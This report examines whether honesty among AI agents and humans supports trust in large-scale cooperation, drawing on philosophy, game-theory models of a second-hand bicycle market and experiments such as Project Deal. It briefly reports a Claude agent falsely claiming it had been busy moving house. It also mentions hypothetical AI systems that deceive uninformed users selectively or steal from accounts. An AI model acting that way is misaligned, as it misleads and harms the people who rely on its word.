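# Can honesty among AI systems and humans support trust in large-scale cooperation?

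## What honesty, trust and cooperation mean here

Philosophers, economists and psychologists have long studied how strangers come to rely on one another's word. That question now applies to AI systems too, because people have begun to let AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out tasks with little supervision) speak and bargain for them. Suppose a woman in Lisbon wants a second-hand bicycle, a man in Oslo has one to sell, and each asks an AI agent to handle it. The agents find each other on a marketplace, exchange a few messages about the frame, the brakes and the price, and close the deal. The agents have never dealt with each other before, and the two people will never meet.

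Something close to this has already happened. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of the AI company each had $100 to spend and let agents running on its Claude models trade their belongings on their behalf. In one week of December 2025, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and nobody approved a deal before it closed. But these buyers and sellers were colleagues, and a seller whose agent had misdescribed a snowboard would have had to hand it over in person. The buyer in Lisbon has no such protection. She depends on what the seller tells his agent about the bicycle, what his agent tells hers, and what her agent tells her. Different kinds of faults can enter at any of these steps.

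### Honesty and truthfulness

An honest speaker says only what it believes to be true and has no intent to mislead. A truthful speaker says only what is in fact true. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, set out the difference for AI systems as a matter of logic:

- A system is honest if, for every statement S, it states S only if it believes S.
- It is undeluded if it believes S only if S is true.
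- It is truthful if it states S only if S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must therefore be truthful, but honesty alone doesn't guarantee truthfulness. If the man in Oslo bought his bicycle from someone who lied about its age, he may tell his agent in good faith that it dates from 2022 when it dates from 2018. If the agent then repeats the date, both have been honest but not truthful.

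A statement can also be true but dishonest, though examples are harder to construct. If a seller believes his frame is aluminium but calls it titanium to raise the price, and it is in fact titanium, he has told the truth while trying to lie. Nobody could do this regularly, which is presumably why Evans and colleagues consider a fully truthful system almost certain to be honest as well. A more common case is a true statement that misleads. Suppose the seller's agent truthfully writes that the brakes were new in spring but leaves out that they failed in June. This is honest under the logical definition above, because the agent believes everything it wrote. Levine (2014), a communication researcher who studies lying, instead defines honest communication by the absence of deceptive purpose, and counts omission and evasion as forms of deception. In this report, a statement is honest only if the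 speaker believes it and has no deceptive purpose.

Honesty is also harder to check than truthfulness. Inspecting the bicycle shows whether the description is truthful, but judging whether the agent was honest requires knowing what it believed, and it is unclear what would count as a belief in an AI system. In *Project Deal*, one of two agents arranging a day out with an employee's dog excused a late reply by falsely saying that it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human chatting online. Whether that was dishonest depends on which beliefs and intentions one attributes to Claude.

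Partly for this reason, Evans and colleagues would hold AI systems to truthfulness first. They also worry that a rule demanding only honesty would give a system an incentive to come to believe false statements that bring rewards. Another of their worries is that an honest speaker can still pass on a falsehood. For example, a company's spokesperson may sincerely repeat what her colleagues know to be false, and one might then say that the company lied although she did not. The seller's agent in Oslo could easily be in her position.

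### Cooperation and the Prisoner's Dilemma

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes problems of cooperation as situations in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. Cooperation is hardest when each agent could gain by letting the other down. In this report, cooperation means acting for the joint benefit despite that incentive.

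Game theorists study the difficulty through the Prisoner's Dilemma. The seller's agent can send the bicycle as described or send a wreck. The buyer's agent can send good money or a payment that will bounce. Parcel and payment cross on the way, so neither side can wait to see what the other has done. Call the decent choice "cooperate" and the other one "defect", and let the numbers stand for how good each outcome is, the buyer's number first:

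| | Seller cooperates | Seller defects |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Buyer defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the seller cooperates, the buyer gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the seller defects, the buyer gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The buyer does better by defecting either way, and the same holds for the seller. Two players who reason like this end with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. When the players meet only once, mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player can do better by changing only their own choice.

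Before the exchange, each agent might write "I will cooperate if you will". Such messages are cheap talk, meaning that they bind nobody and sending them doesn't affect the payoffs. Under standard theory, they should change nothing here, for two reasons. First, the message doesn't reveal whether its sender means to cooperate or cheat, because both kinds of player want the other side to cooperate and so have the same reason to send it. Second, even if the buyer's agent knew the seller's promise was sincere, its best reply would still be to defect, because 5 is more than 3.

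Talk can help when the players' interests are more closely aligned. In the Stag Hunt, another standard game, two hunters do best if both hunt the stag, but a hunter who tries it alone does worse than one who settles for a hare. If one hunter credibly announces "stag", the other has a reason to hunt stag, which gives the first a reason to follow through. Dafoe and colleagues call such an announcement self-committing. A promise in the Prisoner's Dilemma isn't self-committing, so the players need something besides words, such as a binding commitment or the prospect of meeting again.

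All this assumes that the players care only about the payoffs in the table. A person who would feel bad about breaking a promise has different payoffs and so is playing a different game. Finding out how many people, and which AI systems, are like that requires observation.

### Trust as doing without checks

To trust another agent is to rely on it without checking everything it says or does. Trustworthiness is the qualities that justify such reliance, whether or not anyone relies on the agent. One often occurs without the other. A buyer who skips the inspection and receives a broken bicycle trusted an untrustworthy seller. An honest seller with a sound bicycle but no reviews may find no one willing to buy it.

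Trust also differs from cooperation, though many experiments treat them as the same thing. A buyer and seller can cooperate without trusting each other if a marketplace holds the money until an inspector has examined a bicycle. A swindler who trusts the victim to pay but ships nothing is not cooperating. Cooperation doesn't require complete honesty either. The seller's agent can falsely claim that €200 is its lowest price, and both sides may still carry out a deal that leaves them better off. A player who announces "I will defect" and then defects is honest but doesn't cooperate.

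In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) modelled this separation mathematically. They define trust as reduced monitoring, which an observer can measure in a person or a machine without knowing what goes on inside. In the model, pairs of players meet in repeated rounds, and checking whether a partner really cooperated slightly lowers a player's payoff. A player following tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, has to check every round. A "trust-based cooperator" also starts with tit-for-tat, but once the partner's observed cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a set margin, the player cooperates every round and checks only occasionally, at random. If a check shows that the partner defected, the player returns to tit-for-tat permanently.

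Perret and colleagues included an exploiter that cooperates until such a player trusts it, then defects. In their main setting, trust begins after three good rounds, and the chance of a check is then one in four. Their formulas also apply to the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with half a point deducted for each check. With these payoffs, the exploiter earns 2.5 points in each of the first three rounds, then 5 points a round until a check exposes it, which takes about four rounds on average, and 1 point a round after that. Over fifty rounds it collects about 70 points, against about 143 for a partner that follows the trust-based rule and keeps cooperating. If the relationship lasts only seven rounds, the exploiter comes out ahead by about 22 points to 19.

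Perret and colleagues then let successful strategies spread by imitation through a population of 100. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trust-based cooperation became the most common strategy when checks were moderately expensive, and its presence raised overall cooperation. It also made players more forgiving, because a trusting player overlooks accidental defections in the rounds it does not check, whereas two tit-for-tat players who always check each other start retaliating after a single accident. However, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma declined when the chance of a check fell from 25% to 4%, so more trust was not always better. The model fixes these settings in advance and does not let lost trust return, so its numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates for real markets.

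Some philosophers would object to the behavioural definition of trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* lists as an open question whether someone who monitors another beyond a certain point genuinely trusts them. The behavioural definition treats trust as a matter of degree, and there is a strong case for preferring it with AI systems, because their reports about their own attitudes are poor evidence. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, paired three models, all since superseded, with copies of themselves and tried to build trust between them through friendly conversation and other methods. They then measured trust with a psychological questionnaire, investment games with money at stake, and how readily one copy gave way to the other's arguments. The questionnaire answers had either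 little correlation with the behaviour or a strongly negative one, so a model's statement that it trusts its partner is a poor guide to how it will act.

### Belief without a track record

The trust-based cooperator needs several rounds of good conduct before it relaxes, but the buyer in Lisbon deals with this seller only once. Strangers therefore need some basis other than shared history for relying on each other, and part of that basis seems to be how people listen.

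According to truth-default theory, summarised in Levine's *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, people believe what others tell them unless something prompts suspicion. They do so without weighing evidence, and the possibility that the speaker is lying does not occur to them until something raises it, such as an evident motive to deceive or a direct request to judge whether someone is honest. For example, research assistants in psychology laboratories often pose as fellow participants, and real participants almost never suspect them (Levine, 2021, *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*). In studies that ask people to judge honesty, they usually tell lies from truths with about 54% accuracy. Levine argues that without such a prompt, people detect almost no lies as they are told.

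Levine thinks this default is worthwhile, despite the risk of being fooled, wherever most people are honest and being fooled does little harm, which he takes to be true of most conversation. General suspicion doesn't help, because suspicious people catch more lies but also reject more truths, and the gains and losses roughly cancel. People detect lies better when they attend to content, considering whether the story is plausible, what motive the speaker has, and whether the facts support it. This amounts to verification, which means checking a claim by evidence that does not depend on the speaker's word, and it takes the effort that the default saves.

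*Lie–truth judgments*, by Levine and Street, compares the theory with a rival, the "adaptive lie detector" account, on which people reason from whatever information they have. The two propose different mechanisms but agree on many predictions about behaviour. Online, people may even lean towards disbelief. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants, *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, in which people more often rejected true information than accepted false information. The meta-analysis also found more scepticism towards headlines presented as social media posts than towards plain text. These results do not refute Levine, because a request to rate a headline is itself a trigger in his sense, but they suggest that the default weakens where people have learned to expect deception.

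### Strangers in large numbers

A small group needs little trust in strangers, because it contains few of them. A village of a hundred people has only 4,950 possible pairs, and its members meet repeatedly, remember who cheated and tell their neighbours. *Trust and reciprocity* describes such relations as resting on co-presence, reciprocity and memory, and contrasts them with trust proper, which belongs to impersonal relations between strangers. A marketplace of a million traders has some 500 billion possible pairs, and in nearly all of them the two traders have never dealt with each other. A trader can check everything, deal only with acquaintances, or extend some trust to strangers.

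Generalised trust is the willingness to trust strangers. Newton and Zmerli, in *Three forms of trust and their association*, report that many writers think it matters most in a large, mobile and mixed "society of strangers", where trusting particular people one knows is not enough. Surveys usually measure it by asking whether most people can be trusted or whether one has to be very careful. *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?* points out that the answers are hard to compare because respondents differ in how wide a circle they picture when they hear "most people"; a villager who says yes, for example, may be thinking only of other villagers.

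AI agents widen the circle of cooperation further and weaken an old safeguard. Neighbours can compare notes on a liar who tells everyone the same story. Evans and colleagues warn that an AI system that talks to each person separately could deceive those who know least about a subject and tell the truth to those who would notice a lie. Because people in large societies don't all know one another, they have usually relied on institutions such as courts, auditors and marketplaces with rules. People then have to trust the institutions, and the chapter on *trust in institutions and governance* (2020) in the *Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy* observes that the mechanisms that support trust between two people or in a small community are often unavailable for this.

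When people and AI systems must deal with one another as strangers and in very large numbers, three questions arise. Do they have to be truthful before they can trust each other, or can trust have another basis? Can people use AI to make one another more honest? Does openness in institutions lead the people inside them to behave honestly?

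## The view that trust depends on truthfulness

Many philosophers have held that people can trust one another only if they tell the truth. If they are right, the buyer in Lisbon can safely skip the inspection only where sellers and their agents mostly tell the truth. Defenders of this view disagree about how strict the requirement is. Immanuel Kant permitted no lies, while David Lewis, Sissela Bok and Bernard Williams, all writing since the 1970s, allowed some. These philosophers usually use "truthfulness" to mean honesty as defined above.

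### Kant and the murderer at the door

In 1797 the French writer Benjamin Constant attacked a "German philosopher" who thought it a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether our friend is hiding in our house. Constant argued that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. Kant (1797), in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*, took the remark as aimed at himself and defended the strict position. His argument runs roughly as follows:

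1. Contracts, and all the rights that rest on them, depend on people believing one another's declarations.
2. Whoever lies does what they can to bring it about that declarations "find no credit".
3. A lie therefore wrongs mankind in general, even if it wrongs no particular person.
4. The laws of contract would become uncertain and useless if they admitted even the smallest exception to the duty of truthfulness.

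Kant concludes that the duty is unconditional and that we owe it to the murderer as well.

The second step is weak as a claim about effects. If I lie to a murderer and nobody else hears of it, people will go on signing contracts as before. Kant seems to know this, because he writes that the liar destroys credit only "so far as in me lies", and that such a lie does wrong formally rather than materially. His total ban on lying therefore rests on his view of what a moral principle is, since the damage that lies do to trust would show only that lying must be rare.

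One remark in the essay does connect strictness with trust. Kant says that a man who is asked whether he means to speak the truth, and who first wants to consider possible exceptions, is already a potential liar. Listeners respond to a speaker's general policy as well as to single statements. If the seller's agent in Oslo will lie whenever it judges that a lie would do more good, the buyer's agent has to consider whether each message is such a lie. But a narrow exception that everyone understands does little to weaken trust. A seller's willingness to lie to a murderer gives a buyer no reason to doubt what he tells her about brakes.

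Kant's rule is narrower than its reputation suggests. It covers only declarations that the speaker cannot avoid making, so a person who can stay silent may do so. Wood (2011) points out that Kant uses "lie" as a technical term for an intentional untruth that violates a duty, especially a duty of right, and has a separate word for untruths that violate no such duty. Mertens (2016), in *On Kant's Duty to Speak the Truth*, thinks nobody can salvage Kant's position, but reads Kant's essay as a contribution to the philosophy of law, in which truthfulness is a legal duty because no legal order could exist without it.

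### Lewis on language

Lewis (1975), in *Languages and Language*, asked what makes it true that a group speaks one language and not another. He treated a language as a pairing of sentences with meanings, and argued that a convention of truthfulness and trust ties one of the countless possible pairings to a group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people are truthful in a language if they utter a sentence only when they believe what it means in that language, and trusting if they believe what others' sentences mean in it. The convention exists when everyone does both, everyone believes that the others do, and this belief gives each person a reason to do the same.

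Truthfulness and trust support each other. If bicycle sellers wrote "new brakes" in ads for bicycles with new and worn brakes alike, buyers would learn to ignore the phrase, and a seller whose brakes were new would have no reason to use it. A seller can deceive buyers with the phrase only while enough other sellers use it truthfully.

Lewis said that a convention can survive a few exceptions, so his argument doesn't rule out all lying. It may not even rule out a trade full of liars, because a shared language needs a great deal of truthfulness, but not from every group that uses it. Used-car dealers could lie about mileage for decades without "mileage" losing its meaning, because everyone else would go on using the word correctly. AI agents could also exploit the meanings of words without helping to sustain them, since they learn those meanings from text that people have already written.

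### Bok on trust as a shared resource

Bok's *Lying* (1978) is about the damage that lies do in ordinary life and in professions such as medicine. She argues that a society would collapse if its members could not tell truthful messages from deceptive ones. Well before that, she argues, individuals would be in danger because they could no longer depend on others even when searching for food and shelter. WWURA's *Lying*, a review of the book, quotes her claim that when trust in veracity "shatters or wears away, institutions collapse". Time quotes a passage in which she compares trust to air and water as a good that society has to protect.

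The comparison helps explain why people lie even though lying harms everyone. A liar keeps the whole gain from a successful lie, while the loss of trust falls on all speakers, including honest ones. Bok describes liars as free riders who want others to be truthful but exempt themselves. The situation resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players.

Bok arrives at a "Principle of Veracity", which *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* describes as a very strong moral presumption against lying. The presumption can be overcome. According to EBSCO's summary of the book, Bok examines lies that people often consider justifiable, including those told in wartime, to protect confidentiality, and in research and medicine. She asks the would-be liar to look first for a truthful alternative, and then to consider whether a public of reasonable people would accept the excuse.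 This puts the burden of proof on the liar, who tends to overrate the lie's benefits and overlook its effect on trust.

### Williams on why honesty must matter for its own sake

Williams (2002), in *Truth and Truthfulness*, starts from the claim that people cannot cooperate unless each is willing to rely on the others. They may be willing because the others fear punishment, want future business, or are simply trustworthy. Williams does not assume that people are selfish. In his standard case, as in the Stag Hunt, both sides like joint success best, but the worst outcome for each is doing their part when the other does not, so each needs some assurance that the other will do theirs.

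Self-interest gives two people enough reason to trust each other when they plainly want the same thing. In many other dealings, nothing obvious keeps a speaker honest, but people can't treat every statement as dangerous. Williams argues that these dealings require what he calls Sincerity, a settled disposition to say what one believes, and that people must value it for its own sake. He pairs it with Accuracy, the habit of taking trouble to get things right, because a sincere but careless speaker is also unreliable.

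Honesty motivated only by self-interest isn't enough to support trust. Suppose the seller's agent tells the truth only to protect its reputation. If it meets a buyer it could fool without anyone finding out, it no longer has a reason to be honest. The buyer's agent can foresee this, and so has no reason to trust it in the first place. Williams makes a similar objection to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued that self-interested players in a Prisoner's Dilemma would see the benefit of becoming "constrained maximizers", disposed to cooperate under suitable conditions. Williams replies that if the players have only self-interest to go on, each will fear that the other won't keep to the constraint, and they will be back in the dilemma.

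Williams denies that valuing honesty for its own sake is a useful pretence. In his account, something has intrinsic value if human beings need, or nearly need, to treat it as good in itself, and if they can do so coherently by relating it to other things they care about. They can relate honesty to a sense of honour, for example, or to a dislike of manipulating people. He stresses that the people in his argument have temptations and reflect on their reasons, unlike devices whose behaviour is merely predictable. The argument may therefore apply less well to AI systems. A buyer who could establish by other means that an agent would reliably tell the truth wouldn't need to know whether it valued honesty.

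Williams rejects Kant's exceptionless rule for a reason that also makes honesty more demanding in one respect. Hearers rely on what a speaker implies as well as on what the speaker literally asserts. If a woman tells you that someone has been opening your mail, and you later discover that she did it, she hasn't lied, but you would be foolish to trust her again. A long religious and philosophical tradition condemned every lie but permitted some misleading truths. Its favourite story is about Saint Athanasius, who was rowing on a river when his persecutors came the other way and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he answered, and rowed on. Williams thinks this tradition makes a fetish of assertion. In his view, if deceiving the persecutors was justified, a lie would have been no worse.

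He does find the distinction useful in a few adversarial settings with firm rules. British ministers may not lie to Parliament, though they may omit a good deal, so persistent questioners can force them to choose between the truth and an embarrassing silence. Elsewhere, how much honesty people owe each other depends on their relationship. Someone who lies to the murderer has nothing to regret, but someone who lies to an old woman to spare her pointless pain should feel that something has been lost, even if the lie was right, because the two of them normally owe each other the truth.

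Strangers are a harder case for this account. Williams calls it bad advice to trust someone when all one knows about them is that they speak the same language. But he adds that people in modern societies reasonably expect an official or employee of a well-run organisation not to mislead them, even if they have never met. That trust depends on the organisation as well as the individual's honesty.

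### How much lying a market can survive

Apart from Kant's ban on lying, these arguments don't specify how rare lying has to be. We can use a small model to calculate an answer for one simple market.

Suppose half of all second-hand bicycles are sound and buyers cannot tell which. A share *h* of sellers is honest and describes every bicycle correctly, while the rest always say "sound". Of 100 bicycles on offer, 50 are sound, and their sellers all say so. The other 50 are unsound, and dishonest sellers call 50(1 − *h*) of them sound. The chance that a bicycle is sound, given that its seller calls it sound, is therefore

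50 / [50 + 50(1 − *h*)] = 1 / (2 − *h*).

Suppose a buyer gains 1 from a sound bicycle and loses 2 on an unsound one. If the probability that a bicycle is sound is *p*, her expected gain is *p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 2. This is positive only if *p* is above 2/3, which requires *h* to be above 1/2.

| Share of honest sellers | Chance that "sound" is true | Buyers' total gain if they buy every bicycle called sound, per 100 offered |
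|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | −20 |

When one seller in ten lies, buyers lose a fifth of their gains but trade continues. Once fewer than half of sellers are honest, buyers do better not to buy. An honest seller with a sound bicycle then can't sell it, because a liar would describe a faulty one in the same words. Economists call this adverse selection.

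The threshold depends on how much the buyer could lose. If she loses *L* instead of 2 on an unsound bicycle, trade requires an honest share of at least 1 − 1/*L*. With a loss of 10, perhaps because the brakes fail and put her in hospital, at least nine sellers in ten must be honest. With a loss of 1 or less, buyers would keep buying even if every seller said "sound" whatever the bicycle's condition. So trade can continue despite some lying, but how much varies a great deal from one kind of claim to another.

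Sincere mistakes can do as much damage as lies. Suppose every seller is honest but overlooks half of all defects. For every 50 sound bicycles, sellers will describe 25 unsound ones as sound, and the chance that "sound" is true falls to 0.67, just as it does when half the sellers lie. The buyer's gains depend on truthfulness, and honesty helps her only insofar as it produces true statements.

The model leaves out inspections, refunds and reputations, any of which could keep trade going with fewer honest sellers. It also treats sellers as separate people, which may be too optimistic for AI agents. If 60% of sellers use agents built on the same AI model, and an update makes those agents describe every bicycle as sound, the share of honest sellers can drop from 100% to 40% at once.

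### The case for truthful AI

Evans and colleagues make a closely related argument about AI systems. A listener who can't tell an AI system's true statements from its false ones can either believe what it says and sometimes be deceived, or disbelieve it and miss out on the true statements too. For example, an insurer's AI system might falsely tell a patient that her policy doesn't cover an effective treatment. If she believes it, she may go without the treatment. If she has learned to ignore such systems, she will also ignore one that correctly tells her she is covered.

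A person relying on an AI system could check each of its claims, but this is hard when there are many claims, the evidence is difficult to obtain, or the reasoning behind them is confidential. Evans and colleagues therefore favour general standards of truthfulness, which would let people rely on AI statements without checking most of them. Because no system can be perfectly truthful, they propose starting with a ban on "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system built at the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false.

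Evans and colleagues expect truthful AI systems to help cooperation in several ways. A system could tell a buyer what the seller knows about a second-hand car, allowing a sale that adverse selection would otherwise prevent. It could act as a trusted go-between in negotiations, or observe scientists collecting data and vouch that nobody invented the results. It could also confirm afterwards whether the parties had kept an agreement. A truthful agent may still defect, but Evans and colleagues would extend the standard to commitments, counting an AI system's promise as false if the system breaks it without a substantial and unpredictable reason.

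One objection is that a buyer who distrusts the seller may also distrust his claim to be using a truthful system. Evans and colleagues reply that an outside body could publish a list of companies whose systems it has certified and remove those that cheat. They also suggest that trust can grow in steps. Many people who would understate a scratch on a bicycle frame would hesitate to lie outright about which AI system they were using. If the buyer trusts the seller that far, he can rely on the system's description of the scratch. The first reply depends on the certifier being competent and honest, and on users being able to tell that the system they are talking to is the one it examined. The second seems weaker for strangers, because it requires some initial trust.

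Evans and colleagues also cite research in which differences in generalised trust accounted for a fifth of the variation in income per head between countries, and they suggest that truthfulness standards might be worth tens of billions of dollars a year by 2030. These figures are at most evidence that the subject could matter. Trust may make countries richer, but wealth and good courts may also make people more trusting. Nobody has measured whether truthful AI raises trust between people in the way the paper describes.

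The proposal also has drawbacks. Some falsehoods are useful, such as those that protect a whistleblower or support undercover police work. Evans and colleagues answer that an AI system can refuse to comment, provided it refuses consistently enough that its silence reveals nothing, and that the law could permit a few closely supervised exceptions. A system granted an exception should still be truthful about when it might say false things. Evans and colleagues also recognise that the more people trust AI statements, the more they will risk on them, and the more harm a rare falsehood can do.

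Anthropic has adopted a strict form of this view for its own models. Its constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct it wants from Claude, and says that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. This rules out white lies and false impressions created by technically true statements or selective framing. Anthropic does not make honesty an absolute constraint, but describes it as close to one. The standard applies to sincere assertions, so Claude may write fiction or argue a side on request, and it may decline to share information.

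In practice this standard is nearly as strict as Kant's, and Athanasius would not meet it, but the reasons for it are closer to those of Bok and Williams. Anthropic argues that people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them as these systems become more capable and influential, and that Claude talks with so many people that a lie which seems justified in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. This is a good reason for an AI system to be stricter than a person, since a model disposed to tell kind lies may tell millions of them, and its users can find out about the policy. How far models meet the standard is a separate matter, which depends on whether anyone can check it.

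### What people do when they can talk

Experiments with people have repeatedly contradicted the standard prediction that cheap talk changes nothing in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) combined experiments from 1958 to 1992 and found that face-to-face discussion raised cooperation in one-shot games by roughly 45 percentage points. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) analysed 45 effects and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation on average, with 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. Two strangers' AI agents on a marketplace would exchange written messages, so the smaller figure is probably more relevant, if either applies to machines at all.

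These results show that cheap talk works better among people than theory predicts, but they don't show that truthfulness is the reason, because people who talk also come to like one another and feel part of a group. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) examined more directly what people said. In its experiment, player A could stay out, which gave both players $5, or go in and let player B choose. B could take $14 and leave A with nothing, or accept $10 and give A a five-in-six chance of $12. Because A could get nothing either way, A could never be sure that B had cheated.

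When the players couldn't communicate, 56% of A players went in and 44% of B players cooperated. When B could first send A a written message, the figures rose to 74% and 67%. Many of the messages contained promises. Going in earns A $10 on average if B cooperates, so it beats the safe $5 only if B cooperates more than half the time. On average, going in earned A about $4.40 without messages and about $6.70 with them, so trusting B became worthwhile even though a third of the B players still took the $14. As in the bicycle market, people's words had to be reliable enough for the stakes, but not perfectly reliable.

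Honesty towards strangers also differs between countries. Gächter and Schulz (2016), in *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, had 2,568 young people in 23 countries roll a die in private and report the result. A report of one to five paid that many units of money, and a six paid nothing. Honest reports would average 2.5. Participants generally claimed more than this but far less than the maximum of 5, and they claimed more in countries with more corruption, tax evasion and political fraud. Many seem to have been dishonest only to the extent that they could justify it to themselves, for instance by rolling again and reporting the better result. The correlation fits Bok's fear that dishonesty spreads through institutions, but it can't show whether weak institutions cause dishonesty or result from it.

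Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019), in *Civic Honesty around the Globe*, handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels, police stations and other places in 40 countries to see whether staff would contact the owner. Staff did so for 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those containing about $13. In three countries where the researchers also tried about $94, the rate rose to 72%. Pure self-interest would predict the opposite pattern. The study is only indirect evidence about whether people believe what they say, because returning a wallet is not the same as making a true statement. But it suggests that many people care about being honest even with strangers who could never punish them, as Williams's argument requires. It also shows that societies carry on when a large minority, or even a majority, fail such a test.

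### Lies that raise trust

The most direct challenge to this view is *Prosocial Lies*, by Emma Levine (not the Levine of truth-default theory) and Schweitzer (2015), which found that some lies increase trust. Participants experienced or observed a lie that gave someone other than the liar more money, sometimes at the liar's expense. They then played a trust game, in which a player can pass money to a partner, the money grows, and the partner decides how much to return. Participants passed more money to people who had told these lies than to people who had told a selfish truth.

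This counts against the claim that every lie destroys trust. But participants compared a generous liar with an honest person who had kept more for himself, so they may have been rewarding generosity. In a further study, Levine and Schweitzer separated the effects of generosity and deception, and found that intentions mattered far more than deception in this game.

The trust game also measures whether a player expects the partner to be kind when dividing money. Levine and Schweitzer call this benevolence-based trust and distinguish it from integrity-based trust, the belief that someone will keep to principles such as honesty. They designed a second game to measure integrity-based trust, in which a player either relies on a partner's statement or pays to verify it. In this game, participants were less willing to rely on people who had told kind lies.

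By trust, Kant, Lewis, and Evans and colleagues mean relying on someone's word without checking it, and the experiments support their view of that kind of trust. The earlier result still limits the view, because people can have good reason to trust someone with money even if they would check that person's statements. For example, someone might happily let an AI agent that tells kind lies choose a birthday present for her, but still pay a mechanic to look at a bicycle it recommends.

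## The view that verification and enforcement can replace honesty

On a rival view, strangers can cooperate whatever they tell each other, as long as cheating is impossible or would leave the cheater worse off. The buyer in Lisbon could order a bicycle from the seller in Oslo without knowing whether he is honest, if she knew that he would lose more than he gained by sending a broken one, or that the marketplace would hold her money until an inspector had checked the bicycle.

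Evans and colleagues accept that a truthful system could defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma without saying anything false about its actions or plans. The seller's agent could describe the bicycle accurately, make no promise about delivery and keep the money. Evans and colleagues also imagine a truthful system that steals from other people's accounts to increase its owner's bank balance. They still expect truthful systems to tend towards cooperation, because such systems would find it much harder to deceive others systematically. But the buyer needs some further reason to expect delivery, and on the rival view that reason is enough without honesty.

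### Trust as encapsulated interest

The political theorist Russell Hardin (2004), in *Internet Capital*, explains trust by the interests of the person trusted. Suppose you and I regularly do things for each other, and I am quite sure you want the relationship to continue. You then have a strong reason of your own to look after my interests, though you may still let me down. Hardin says your interests "encapsulate" mine, and that this is why I trust you. He accepts that people sometimes trust someone because of that person's character or moral commitments, but thinks this is much less common.

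Williams's objection is that a self-interested person will cheat whenever nobody can find out. Hardin's account escapes this objection only where the relationship has a future and cheating is likely to be discovered. Hardin acknowledges that nobody can have such a relationship with vast numbers of people, so trust in his sense can't regulate our dealings with everyone.

Hardin draws on David Hume, who thought that a very small society could keep order without a government but that a large one needs a government to enforce promises. Between these two cases, people rely on reputation and on certification, such as a professional body's tests for plumbers.

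Hardin thinks a seller's reputation matters because of the seller's interest in future business, although people usually think of a reputation as a record of past conduct. His example is John Wanamaker, who advertised that his Philadelphia department store would take back anything it sold for a full refund, at a time when virtually every other seller left buyers to look out for themselves. Customers didn't have to judge Wanamaker's character, because he would have lost business by refusing refunds. Hardin says that when he buys from a shop, trust is not an issue and only the shop's competence matters.

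Hardin describes online games in which millions of anonymous players follow the rules without trusting one another or caring about fairness, because the software restricts their moves so that they cannot cheat.

Self-interest doesn't explain everything people expect of strangers. The staff who returned lost wallets in the experiment by Cohn and colleagues had no relationship with the owners to protect. But few people would risk much on this kind of goodwill. Hardin asks who you would sell your house to if the buyer's promise to make monthly payments for twenty years were legally unenforceable.

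### How likely detection has to be

A short calculation shows when a player gains nothing by cheating. Suppose a buyer and a seller repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each round, they play another with probability *d*. If one of them defects, the other notices with probability *q* before the next round. Once a defection is noticed, both defect for the rest of the game. For now, suppose that nobody is wrongly accused.

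A player who defects against a cooperating partner gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. If the partner notices, the player gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 2 each time. The expected number of later rounds is *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …, which equals *d*/(1 − *d*). Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

2 ≤ *q* × 2 × *d*/(1 − *d*), or *q* ≥ (1 − *d*)/*d*.

A player who gets away with cheating faces the same choice again in the next round, so the condition also covers repeated cheating.

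| Chance of another round, *d* | Expected later rounds | Lowest *q* that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

When *d* is 0.8, a player needs to notice only one defection in four to deter cheating. The random checks in the model by Perret and colleagues, which happened in a quarter of rounds, would be just enough. If *d* is below 0.5, even certain detection won't deter cheating, because too little of the relationship is left to lose. *d* can also represent how much a player cares about the next round compared with this one, so an impatient player is as hard to deter as one who is about to leave. The calculation doesn't include anything the players say to each other.

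The condition also depends on the stakes. If cheating yields *T* instead of 5, the lowest sufficient *q* is (*T* − 3)/2 times the figure in the table. When *d* is 0.8, a player must notice three defections in four if cheating yields 9, and no amount of detection is enough if it yields more than 11. So a long and friendly relationship may support small favours but not the sale of a house.

Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each player expects the other to defect, both will defect, however long they play. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007) summarises the "folk theorem" of repeated games, under which patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each of them at least what they could secure alone. With the payoffs here, these include 3 each, 1 each and many unequal divisions.

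### Why strangers need honest reports

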